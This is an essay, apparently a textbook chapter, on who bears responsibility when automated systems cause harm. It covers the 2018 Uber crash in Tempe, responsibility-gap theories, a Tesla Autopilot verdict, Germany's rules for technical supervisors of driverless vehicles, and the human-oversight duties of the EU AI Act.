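Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Vasquez had begun her training under the two-person system and switched to working alone in late October. The change removed a colleague who might have noticed a hazard or objected to the use of a phone.

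Video from inside the car shows that Vasquez spent 34 percent of her driving time looking down at the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came one lap before the crash, on the same stretch of road. Her streaming account was playing a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but its data showed no activity. Her lawyers later said that she had been looking at a messaging program on a work phone on her knee while the show played on her other phone, which would also have taken her eyes off the road. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting.

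Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. Research in aviation, air traffic control and industrial monitoring has repeatedly found that people watch a usually reliable system too little, a problem called automation complacency. People detect failures less well when failures are rare, so an operator is likely to become a worse safeguard as the automation improves. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation. Its vice-chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote that the crash was predictable except for the exact time and place.

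Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its rule against phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. Every car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings unless someone had reported a possible violation. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's, and she received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017. Uber did remind operators of the rule, but few engineers would accept a reminder as the control for a known mechanical fault. True Story Award's *I'm the Operator* describes a poster in the company's garage with the words "It Can Wait" and a picture of a driver staring at a phone.

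Uber's self-driving division had over 1,000 employees, but managing such risks was nobody's main job. The division had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations handled safety alongside other duties, without experience in safety management. Companies did not have to apply to Arizona before testing a self-driving car with someone inside, and the operators needed only an ordinary driving licence. Germany has since set legal qualifications for people who supervise driverless vehicles.

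### Who faced charges

The prosecutor's office in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had previously worked with Uber and passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In a one-page letter, Sheila Polk (2019), the Yavapai County Attorney, concluded that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons. She also thought the video of the collision probably did not accurately show what had happened, and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

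In the video, Herzberg became visible only about two seconds before impact, which made the crash look almost unavoidable. But when police drove the same car slowly toward the site at night, the driver could see an officer standing in for Herzberg from 637 feet away.

After Uber was cleared, the case went back to Maricopa County, where prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. No engineer or manager faced charges. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation, arguing that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. "It was not a question of if but when it was going to happen," he said. The prosecutor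 answered that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road.

The NTSB likewise named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Visual Expert, a website critical of both the police and the federal investigations, argues that this conclusion contradicts the agency's own analysis of how poorly people supervise automation.

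The criticism is only partly right. Complacency can explain why anyone's mind would wander after 73 uneventful laps, but streaming a television show goes well beyond that, and Vasquez knew the rule and could have followed it. Still, replacing her would have done little to prevent the next crash, because the next operator would have had the same dull task, a camera no one monitored and no colleague in the car. If the purpose is prevention, Uber's arrangements deserved attention first.

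### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Elish argued that human operators of automated systems can become a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the moral and legal blame for a failure and protecting the technology's reputation at their own expense. Operators in this position may have made a real mistake, but they take far more of the blame than their control over the system justifies.

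Boeing's pilots fit the idea much better than Vasquez, who could have taken over at any moment by braking or turning the wheel. But she had no say over the one-second delay, the disabled Volvo brakes, the software's treatment of jaywalkers or the decision that she should work alone. Uber's design made her the main safeguard when all of these failed together, and she was the only person prosecuted.

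Someone can therefore deserve blame and still serve as a crumple zone. The operator's guilt was real, but it also let the public explain the crash simply, without asking who had chosen the braking limits. When engineers write in a safety analysis that the operator will intervene, they are in effect also deciding whom people will blame if she does not.

### Matthias's argument for a gap

Elish was concerned that blame lands on the wrong person. Andreas Matthias had raised a different possibility in 2004, that for some machines there may be no right person. He was writing about machines that learn, such as neural networks, at a time when few of them did anything dangerous. His argument can be set out as follows:

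1. A person can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does only if she had enough control over it. She must have been able to know how it would behave and to choose differently.
2. Some machines learn from experience and alter the rules they act on, so their makers and operators cannot, even in principle, predict everything they will do.
3. Makers and operators therefore lack enough control over some of what these machines do.
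4. Nobody else has that control, and the machine cannot bear responsibility itself.
5. People will go on using such machines, because giving them up is not realistic.
6. Some harms will therefore occur for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

Whether an automated system learns might matter. If an engineer writes every rule for a water company's pump controller, a bad sequence of pump starts follows from something she wrote, and she or a colleague could in principle have found the error. But if the controller revises its own rules each night, the bad sequence may follow from a rule that nobody wrote or has seen.

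Premise 1 is widely accepted. The Tempe crash partly satisfies premise 2, that nobody can predict the machine's behaviour. The software switched between classifying Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other", and no engineer could have predicted its classification at each moment. Matthias had this kind of behaviour in mind. But engineers knew that the software would misclassify some objects, which was part of the reason for having an operator. They also decided what it should do when a classification changed, and their rule discarded Herzberg's past positions. They could guard against such errors without foreseeing this particular one, just as Dennis Thompson thought executives should expect common failings among their staff.

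Premise 3, that makers and operators lack enough control, does not hold for the Tempe crash. Uber could have kept two people in each car, reviewed the recordings, resolved the conflict with Volvo's brakes before testing, or driven more slowly, and Vasquez could have watched the road. Premise 4 also fails in part, because Arizona could have required a safety plan before allowing the tests.

Uber found an option between using a machine and giving it up, the two choices Premise 5 considers. When it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it kept to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, with two people in the car and a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away. Limiting where and how fast a machine operates can restore much of the control that people lose because it is unpredictable.

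The Tempe crash was therefore not a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, and looks more like the problem of many hands. The NTSB attributes the decisions about braking and staffing to the company, so readers cannot tell which engineer proposed the one-second delay or who approved it. Matthias's argument would be stronger for a crash in which the safeguards worked and the operator was attentive, but the car still failed in a way no reasonable test could have revealed.

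### Control without a hand on the wheel

Much of the later debate concerns what sort of control responsibility requires. The phrase "meaningful human control" came from arguments about autonomous weapons, where critics worried that a soldier might approve a target without the time or information to judge it. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a more exact meaning, with two conditions:

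- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person, among those who designed or operate it, who understands what it can do and recognises her own moral responsibility for it.

On this account, a system can be under meaningful human control without anyone steering it. A protective relay can meet this standard if it responds to the faults its engineers care about, and if one of those engineers understands it and accepts responsibility for it. Having a person with her hands near the wheel may not be enough to provide such control.

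Uber's car failed the tracking condition. The people who built it presumably wanted it to avoid pedestrians wherever they crossed, but its predictions did not reliably respond to that reason. The tracing condition is harder to judge. Vasquez knew that she was responsible for watching and had learned about the system's limits in training. But she had no control over the design, and Uber had not properly prepared her for how dozens of uneventful trips would affect her attention. It is also unclear whether any one person on the design side understood both the software's limits and the operators'. The condition would be easier to use if it specified how much understanding is enough. Still, it is useful before deployment, when engineers can ask who could explain the system's weaknesses and whether that person knows the job is theirs.

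Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp went further in 2023, arguing that responsibility gaps do not exist. If an autonomous machine causes harm even though everyone took proper care and its risk was acceptable, they argue, nobody is to blame and this leaves no responsibility gap. If someone is to blame, the blame is indirect and belongs to people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. They see the real danger as a "control gap", in which the machine's control over what it does falls short of what an acceptable level of risk requires.

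This account seems to describe Tempe best. The car's control, including its operator, was not good enough for a 45 mph road at night, and the people who had accepted that risk deserved some of the blame. The account also gives engineers a better aim than merely finding someone to blame, because adding safeguards reduces risk. But it relies heavily on a standard of acceptable risk, and no federal safety standard for self-driving systems existed when Uber was testing. It also doesn't explain how to divide indirect blame among hundreds of employees.

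In 2021, Daniel Tigard also denied that there is a responsibility gap, but for a different reason. He regards responsibility as a flexible set of practices, which include judging what an action reveals about someone, demanding an explanation and imposing consequences. One of these may be appropriate when another is not. He thinks people can even direct some of them at machines, for example by correcting or restricting a machine.

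Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the Tempe crash, investigators obtained an explanation, and engineers rewrote the software. But correcting a program does not hold anyone accountable. Its makers still have to explain why they released it as it was, so Tigard's flexible approach to responsibility helps only if people also ask them for that explanation.

### Several gaps instead of one

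Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that the debate had treated responsibility as a single thing. They described four gaps, with technical, organisational and legal causes as well as learning software:

- **Culpability.** Nobody can fairly be blamed for a harm.
- **Moral accountability.** People working with a system cannot understand or explain their own actions or each other's.
- **Public accountability.** Citizens cannot get a proper explanation from public bodies for decisions that affect them.
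- **Active responsibility.** People who design or use a system lack the awareness, ability or motivation to meet their obligations.

This division explains why Tempe can seem to involve a gap even though people were at fault. The culpability gap was small, and so was the gap in moral accountability once investigators had the car's recordings, though Uber's engineers might have struggled to explain its behaviour at the time. The gap in public accountability was larger. In the letter, Polk told the public that Uber had committed no crime but did not explain why, and Arizona had never asked Uber how it planned to keep its operators attentive.

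The gap in active responsibility was the worst of the four. An engineer who disabled Volvo's brakes could assume that the operator would intervene. The staff who moved to one operator could assume that the software was improving, and a supervisor could assume that an operator with no complaints against her was watching the road. Each assumption made someone else's job more important without that person being told. An engineer configuring an automated system can reduce this gap before any accident by writing down what she expects each person to do and checking that they know it and can do it.

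John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that a gap in responsibility is sometimes welcome. In some decisions, every option wrongs somebody. A hospital with too few ventilators, for example, may have to choose which patients get one. People can pretend that such a choice is not tragic, pass it to someone else, or make it themselves and live with the guilt. Danaher suggests that delegating it to a machine might spare people some of that burden, but only if society accepts that nobody will be fully responsible for the result.

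The Tempe crash offers little support for applying this argument to self-driving cars. Uber's engineers did face a trade-off, because a car that brakes at every doubtful object may cause crashes of its own. But they could have eased it by driving more slowly or keeping a second operator in the car, though they would have tested fewer miles. That loss would have been commercial, and accepting a responsibility gap would have excused the people who chose to avoid it. Even where a choice is truly tragic, someone still has to decide how the machine will choose, and an engineer can make that decision carelessly.

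### A jury divides the fault

A Florida jury has since allocated fault between a driver and a manufacturer. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers within a lane and adjusts speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), McGee went through an intersection at about 62 mph while bending down to look for a phone he had dropped. He hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

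On 1 August 2025 the jury assigned two-thirds of the fault to McGee and one-third to Tesla. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million as its share of the compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. *Benavides v. Tesla*, an analysis by WSHB, a law firm that represents defendants, describes the verdict as the first in the US to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

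The case resembles Tempe in that a person looked away from the road while automation was driving, and a safer design might have limited the harm. But the legal question was different. A prosecutor has to decide whether a company committed a crime, while a civil jury can divide fault between two parties, so the jurors did not have to decide whether McGee or Tesla was the sole cause.

Tesla's description of Autopilot also mattered. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the pre-trial ruling mentioned a 2016 advertisement in which a Tesla appeared to drive itself and the person in the driver's seat was said to be "only there for legal reasons". The footage later turned out to have been staged. Uber at least told Vasquez that watching the road was her job. A manufacturer that encourages customers to think the driver is a formality has a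 weaker claim to rely on the driver.

In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused Tesla's request to set the verdict aside, saying that the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, with support from several organisations. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects that the jury found the driver primarily responsible and that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to justify punishment.

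The first objection is weak, since a driver's larger share of the fault does not show that the manufacturer's conduct was acceptable. The second is stronger, because punitive damages require more than an ordinary design mistake, and the appeals court will have to consider what Tesla knew and did.

A coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects instead that the verdict would impose a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry, according to the summary on the Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) page. The Hyatt Regency engineers' appeal to custom failed because a statute contradicted the custom, so Tesla's supporters have a stronger argument if no comparable rule required the missing features. But a jury may still find a common design unreasonable. If industry practice always decided liability, manufacturers could avoid it by all leaving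 out the same safeguard.

Florida's attorney general has also filed arguments in the appeal, according to Electrek, and a state senator proposed a bill to limit manufacturers' liability for advanced driving systems. The bill died in committee in March 2026, although its sponsor could reintroduce it. The Chamber still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

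## Germany's technical supervisor for driverless vehicles

Germany requires a technical qualification from anyone who supervises a vehicle with no driver, whereas Arizona let Uber's operator in Tempe supervise a test car on an ordinary driving licence. Since 2021, sections 1d to 1l of Germany's Road Traffic Act have called this person the technical supervisor (*Technische Aufsicht*) and listed their duties. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's ordinance, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (AFGBV) (2022), added the qualifications.

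The rules cover Level 4 vehicles, which drive themselves within set limits and can bring themselves to a safe stop without a person taking over. In Germany they may drive themselves only in an operating area, such as a network of streets, that the authorities have approved.

Hardly anyone works as a technical supervisor in regular service yet. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), cites a statement of 27 April 2026 by the federal motor transport authority (KBA) that no vehicle in the country held a Level 4 operating permit. The KBA had approved about 250 vehicles for testing Level 3 or Level 4 functions, but tests of autonomous driving normally need a supervisor on site. As a result, there is little German evidence on how well one person can supervise a fleet from a control room.

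### Who the supervisor is and what she must do

The act defines the technical supervisor as the natural person (a human being, not a company) who can deactivate the vehicle while it is operating and approve manoeuvres for it. The supervisor does not steer the vehicle. A separate 2025 ordinance covers remote driving, in which a person outside the vehicle controls it and counts as its driver.

Section 1f gives the supervisor four duties:

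- She must assess a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes, and approve it if the vehicle's data let her judge the situation and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic.
- She must deactivate the autonomous driving function immediately when the vehicle signals that this is necessary.
- She must assess the vehicle's signals about its own condition and take any measures that road safety requires.
- She must contact the passengers immediately when the vehicle has put itself into a safe stop, and take the necessary safety measures.

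Each of the technical supervisor's duties begins with something the vehicle does. A Level 4 vehicle must be able to drive without constant monitoring, so the supervisor is not involved for most of a journey and steps in when a manoeuvre needs her approval. This avoids asking someone to watch an uneventful road for hours, an arrangement that failed in the fatal Tempe crash. But she may have to assess a street she has not been watching, for a vehicle she was not thinking about a moment earlier.

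Under section 14 of the ordinance, a technical supervisor needs a degree in mechanical, vehicle, electrical, aerospace or aircraft engineering, or a state technician's certificate in one of these fields. The supervisor must also complete the manufacturer's training on the vehicle and hold a driving licence for its class. The authorities check the supervisor's criminal and driving records, and more than three penalty points disqualify a candidate.

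The technical supervisor may use helpers if the vehicle's keeper, the person or company that runs it, consents. Helpers need at least three years' experience in transport or the motor trade, but not an engineering qualification. They must retrain with the manufacturer at least once a year and pass a practical test with simulated faults. Those with the right driving licence may also approve manoeuvres.

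The government has amended the ordinance twice, first in July 2023, along with new vehicle registration rules, and then through an act of 12 May 2026. The act began as a bill mainly about digital driving papers and parking checks, *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026). Neither amendment removed the technical qualification or opened the post to companies.

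### A blocked lane

Suppose a driverless shuttle with four passengers comes up behind a delivery van parked in its lane. The only way past is across a solid line, which would break traffic law. The shuttle and the supervisor would then go through these steps:

1. The shuttle puts itself into a minimal-risk state. As Bundesrat's *Gesetz zum autonomen Fahren* (2021) defines it, this means stopping in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on.
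2. The shuttle alerts the supervisor, proposes to pass the van on the left and sends data about the scene.
3. The supervisor contacts the passengers. She investigates what caused the stop and whether it was necessary, and records the result. She may not end the minimal-risk state before doing this.
4. She decides whether to approve the manoeuvre. She needs to see whether anything is coming the other way, and whether someone could step out from behind the van. If the data do not show her enough, she has no duty to approve, and the shuttle waits.
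5. If she approves, the shuttle checks the manoeuvre against the traffic around it and must refuse if it would put anyone in danger.
6. The shuttle stores the time of the approval along with its position and other data.

The shuttle's own check is sensible, since the supervisor's information may be incomplete or a few seconds old. But it could also weaken the supervisor's check. She may approve a doubtful manoeuvre because she expects the shuttle to refuse anything dangerous, and the shuttle's designers may accept a weaker automatic check because a qualified person has already reviewed the manoeuvre.

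A technical fault takes much longer to deal with. If a defect caused the stop, the supervisor must take over the driving manually until the defect is repaired. Remote control works only at walking pace and within six metres of the vehicle, and anyone driving faster must sit inside, so somebody has to travel to the site. If the stopped shuttle endangers traffic, it is removed first, and the supervisor investigates afterwards using the stored driving data.

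Sections 14 and 15 of the ordinance seem to conflict. Section 14 requires the supervisor to use the stored driving data, but section 15 allows only the KBA and the local authority to collect and use the data that the vehicle must record. Section 14 may refer to other records, such as the data the vehicle sent when it stopped. If not, the supervisor has to explain a failure without the best evidence of what happened.

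### Who pays if the manoeuvre goes wrong

Suppose the supervisor approves and the shuttle hits a cyclist while passing the van. The keeper is liable to the cyclist even if nobody was at fault, and generally cannot avoid liability by blaming the software. Liability for injuries is capped at €10 million, twice the limit for ordinary vehicles. The cyclist can claim directly from the keeper's insurer without first finding out whether human error or a software fault caused the crash.

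The supervisor is liable only if she breached her duties negligently or intentionally. This rule is more favorable to her than the one for ordinary drivers, whom German law presumes to be at fault unless they show that they took proper care. If her screen showed the cyclist and she approved the maneuver anyway, the case against her would be strong. If the van hid the cyclist from every camera, a court would have to decide whether she should have noticed that she could not see enough.

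The manufacturer may also be liable, because the shuttle should not have carried out the manoeuvre. This is hard to prove. The German Bundestag's research service reports that insurers who have paid a victim often fail to recover the money from the manufacturer, because the systems are complex and the insurers have limited access to the data. A new EU directive counts software as a product and should make such claims easier. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law.

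Every vehicle on the road must have liability insurance, and the 2021 act requires the keeper's policy to cover the supervisor as well. This protects victims, and it protects a salaried employee from a claim she could not afford.

### The duties of manufacturer and keeper

The supervisor's duties are only a small part of the scheme.

| | Before the vehicle enters service | While it operates |
|---|---|---|
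| Manufacturer | Analyse hazards, prove the vehicle's safety, write the operating manual, obtain the operating permit and offer training | Keep the electronics and radio links secure and report any tampering |
| Keeper | Get the operating area approved, appoint the supervisor, provide her control room and computer systems, and insure the vehicle | Test-drive and check the vehicle daily, inspect it fully every 90 days and have it officially tested every six months |
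| Technical supervisor | Qualify and complete the manufacturer's training | Assess manoeuvres and signals, deactivate the vehicle, contact passengers, and investigate and record stops |

The keeper must do most of the work. Kleemann and Arzt (2021) observe in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland* that the act seems to be written for commercial keepers, and that someone who wanted a driverless car for private use could hardly meet its demands. In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), Bitkom, the digital industry's association, calls the keeper's fixed 90-day inspection disproportionate and the daily test drive unnecessary, because the vehicles constantly diagnose themselves.

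Self-diagnosis can find a failed sensor, but it is less likely to find a fault in the diagnostic system itself, so some independent inspection seems worth keeping. The 90-day interval is fairly arbitrary, though, because it is the same for a shuttle that runs all day and one that runs twice a week.

### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Neither the act nor the ordinance sets a maximum number of vehicles per supervisor. They limit the number indirectly, because the keeper must show that someone can deactivate the vehicles and approve manoeuvres at any time, and the authority must withdraw its approval of the operating area if this is no longer true. But "at any time" could mean either that the controls always work or that someone is always free to use them.

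The difference matters because vehicles have to queue for the supervisor's attention. Suppose that:

- each vehicle needs help at random moments, on average once in every two hours of driving;
- a request takes the supervisor three minutes on average, though some take much longer (mathematically, the times follow an exponential distribution);
- one supervisor works alone, takes requests in order and does nothing else;
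- a vehicle that is waiting sends no further requests.

On these assumptions, a vehicle receives the supervisor's help about 2.4 percent of the time. That is plausible, since the American company Cruise said in 2023 that its staff assisted its driverless cars 2 to 4 percent of the time.

With *n* vehicles, the probability that exactly *k* of them are stopped is proportional to *n*(*n* − 1)…(*n* − *k* + 1) × (3/120)^*k*, where 3 and 120 are the average minutes of help per stop and of driving between stops. If *p* is the probability that none is stopped, the supervisor is busy for a share 1 − *p* of the time, and a stopped vehicle waits an average of 3*n*/(1 − *p*) − 123 minutes before she turns to it.

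| Vehicles | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 0.8 minutes |
| 20 | 48% | 2.3 minutes |
| 30 | 70% | 5.4 minutes |
| 40 | 88% | 12.8 minutes |
| 50 | 98% | 29.9 minutes |

Doubling the fleet from 20 vehicles to 40 makes the average wait more than five times as long. The supervisor's idle time lets her respond quickly. A manager who overlooked this might see that she was idle for half her shift and think she could easily take twice as many vehicles.

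The wait also depends heavily on how carefully she works. If investigating each stop properly raised her average time per stop from three minutes to six, the wait with 20 vehicles would go from 2.3 minutes to about 17. Pressure from people waiting behind the shuttle would give her a strong incentive to investigate less.

A legal limit on the number of vehicles per supervisor would not by itself prevent long waits. Two supervisors who share 40 vehicles have the same ratio as one supervisor with 20, but the average wait falls from 2.3 minutes to 0.8 because whoever is free takes the next request. A ratio also doesn't account for many vehicles stopping together. If 20 vehicles stopped at the same moment, the last would wait nearly an hour for a lone supervisor. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis sent staff so many confirmation requests at dark traffic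 lights that the requests backed up and some cars added to the congestion.

A maximum waiting time would be a better rule than a ratio of vehicles to supervisors. Keepers could show they can meet it by simulating a bad day as well as an average one, and could take on more vehicles as each came to need less help. The limit should depend on the place, since a ten-minute wait in a bus bay may only be annoying, while a one-minute wait on a level crossing could be fatal.

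### Britain and California

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility differently. An *authorised self-driving entity*, typically the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives itself. A *user in charge* is a person in the vehicle who could take control. She is not criminally responsible for how the vehicle drives itself, but she must take over when it properly signals her to. She also keeps duties unrelated to the driving, such as making sure the vehicle is insured.

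For vehicles that will need no user in charge, the British act provides for a licensed *no-user-in-charge operator*, a company responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. In the example of the blocked lane, this company would have to make sure somebody dealt with the shuttle, whereas the German act places the duty on the supervisor personally. The British act leaves most of the detail to regulations, and the government planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

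The British approach suits a control room, where people work in shifts and the company decides how many staff to hire. But as Dennis Thompson saw, when only organisations are held responsible, nobody inside them need feel the duty is theirs. The act partly addresses this by making it an offence to withhold safety information from regulators or give them false information, and the rules can require a company to nominate an individual who answers for that information.

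California's rules focus more on how to reach the remote staff than on who they are. Under Assembly Bill 1777, whose requirements apply from July 2026, a manufacturer of driverless vehicles must keep an emergency telephone line for police and fire crews and fit each vehicle with a voice link that lets them speak to a remote human operator. When officials send an emergency message closing off an area, the manufacturer has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. The bill doesn't require remote operators to have an engineering diploma or set a ratio of staff to vehicles. But unlike the German rules, it sets a deadline in minutes, which an inspector can measure.

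### An engineering office or an operator's job

Parts of the German role resemble engineering. The supervisor must find out why a vehicle stopped and whether it needed to, which may mean telling a dirty sensor from a software fault. She must also interpret the vehicle's reports on its own condition. She directs helpers, documents their training and is personally responsible for the supervision, much as a licensed engineer in North America takes responsible charge of her subordinates' work.

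Most of the evidence suggests that the technical supervisor is not in responsible charge as California defines it. A technician without a degree can qualify for the role, and helpers without a diploma may approve manoeuvres, which is likely to be the bulk of the daily work. The manufacturer and the keeper, not the supervisor, choose the software, the route, the maintenance schedule and the number of vehicles, and California's definition depends on decisions of that kind. The supervisor can deactivate any vehicle she supervises, but she has no power under the rules to refuse additional vehicles.

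The role also lacks the usual features of a profession. The rules do not require a supervisor to belong to a professional body or follow its code of ethics. The ordinance allows fines for running a vehicle without a permit or failing to hand over documents, but not for a supervisor's failure to investigate a stop. An authority that finds her unreliable can object to her appointment, so she could lose the post, but not a licence to practise.

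The title "technical supervisor" matters little. Switzerland also requires someone to supervise driverless vehicles but calls that person an "operator", according to its federal roads office, ASTRA.

The German technical supervisor is therefore best understood as an operator who must hold an engineer's diploma and whose one real engineering task is investigating faults. Companies already complain that the required qualification is too high, according to a 2024 study summarised by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. Their complaint is reasonable for tasks such as approving a path around a delivery van, which takes good eyesight and road sense more than knowledge of mechanics. The requirement is easier to justify when a vehicle stops for no obvious reason and someone has to decide whether it can safely continue. The rules already allow helpers to handle blocked lanes while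 an engineer handles faults, which is a sensible division of labour provided that the engineer is not also responsible for hundreds of vehicles.

Bitkom wants the law to let a company be the supervisor. This would make shifts easier to arrange and put the duty on the body that decides staffing levels, but it would also remove the one named person who must be able to understand the vehicle. It would be better to keep the named supervisor, let her refuse vehicles beyond the number she can safely handle, and require her to record her reasons when she accepts additional ones. Her choice would then be an engineering decision that a board or court could review.

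## Human oversight in the EU AI Act and in experiments

German law gives a named supervisor duties for one kind of machine, whereas the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers AI in fields from hiring to water supply and places its duties mainly on organisations. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses the system under its own authority. The provider must make human oversight possible, and the deployer must choose the people who carry it out.

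These rules apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. AI in some regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, can also be high-risk.

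The list includes AI used as a safety component in supplying water, so it might cover the pump software that burst a main in the example at the start. A component can count as a safety component if its failure endangers people or property. But software that only follows fixed rules may not be AI under the Act, which defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs.

### What the provider must build in

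Article 14 sets out the provider's side of human oversight in five paragraphs, which appear in full on the European Commission's *Article 14* page.

Paragraph 1 requires the system to be designed, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. A hiring program that shows a recruiter only a score out of 100 would probably fail this requirement, because she could not tell what the score was based on.

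Under paragraph 2, human oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in the system's intended use and in any misuse the provider could reasonably foresee. Oversight matters most for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy.

Under paragraph 3, oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The hiring program could block a rejection until the recruiter has opened the application, and the provider could tell employers to allow ten minutes for each file. Recital 73, an explanatory passage reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* page, adds that some systems should have built-in limits they cannot override.

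Paragraph 4 lists what the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated output too readily;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
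- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

The provider must enable the overseer to do these things, but the paragraph does not oblige her to do them. Germany's technical supervisor, by contrast, must deactivate a vehicle when it signals that this is necessary.

Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches faces in a station against a list of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have each confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the law considers it disproportionate, though these are among the fields where a false match could do the most harm.

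The value of a second check depends on whether the two people make the same mistakes. Suppose each checker wrongly accepts 10 percent of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, only 1 percent get past both. If 5 percent of all false matches look so much like the wanted person that they fool everyone, and the checkers' other mistakes are independent, about 5.3 percent get past both. The second check then removes roughly half of the errors instead of nine in ten. Shared mistakes are likely in face recognition because it picks out people who look alike.

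### What the deployer must arrange

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The European Commission's *Article 26* page also lists duties for the organisation as a whole. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. Employers must tell workers before using such a system at the workplace.

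The Act does not define competence or require a qualification, which is understandable for rules that cover both exam marking and power grids. It also sets no limit on the number of decisions one person may oversee and no minimum time for each. The deployer remains free to organise its own staff, so a recruiter with full authority to overrule the hiring program might have thirty seconds for each file.

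*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that companies often point to an organisational chart as proof that they have assigned oversight. A chart shows who reports to whom, but not whether a manager would accept a recruiter's decision to reject the candidate the program recommended.

### When the duties begin

Neither article binds anyone yet. The rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the eight listed areas, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas,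 explains that the Omnibus also clarified the grace period for older systems. A system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly.

Article 14 will not apply directly to cars, trains or farm vehicles, which have their own EU safety laws, and the Omnibus added machinery to this group. The EU would have to write similar requirements into those laws, so engineers who design driverless shuttles or industrial robots cannot assume that Article 14 governs their work.

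The easiest way for providers to show compliance will be to follow harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that give a legal presumption of conformity once the Commission has published references to them. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original 2025 deadline, and the Commission cited the missing standards when it proposed the postponement that November. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission has also yet to publish guidelines on how the high-risk requirements, risk management and quality management apply. The Act as passed in 2024 required the Commission to write guidelines that also cover Article 14. Until a standard or guideline defines effective oversight, providers have to define it themselves.

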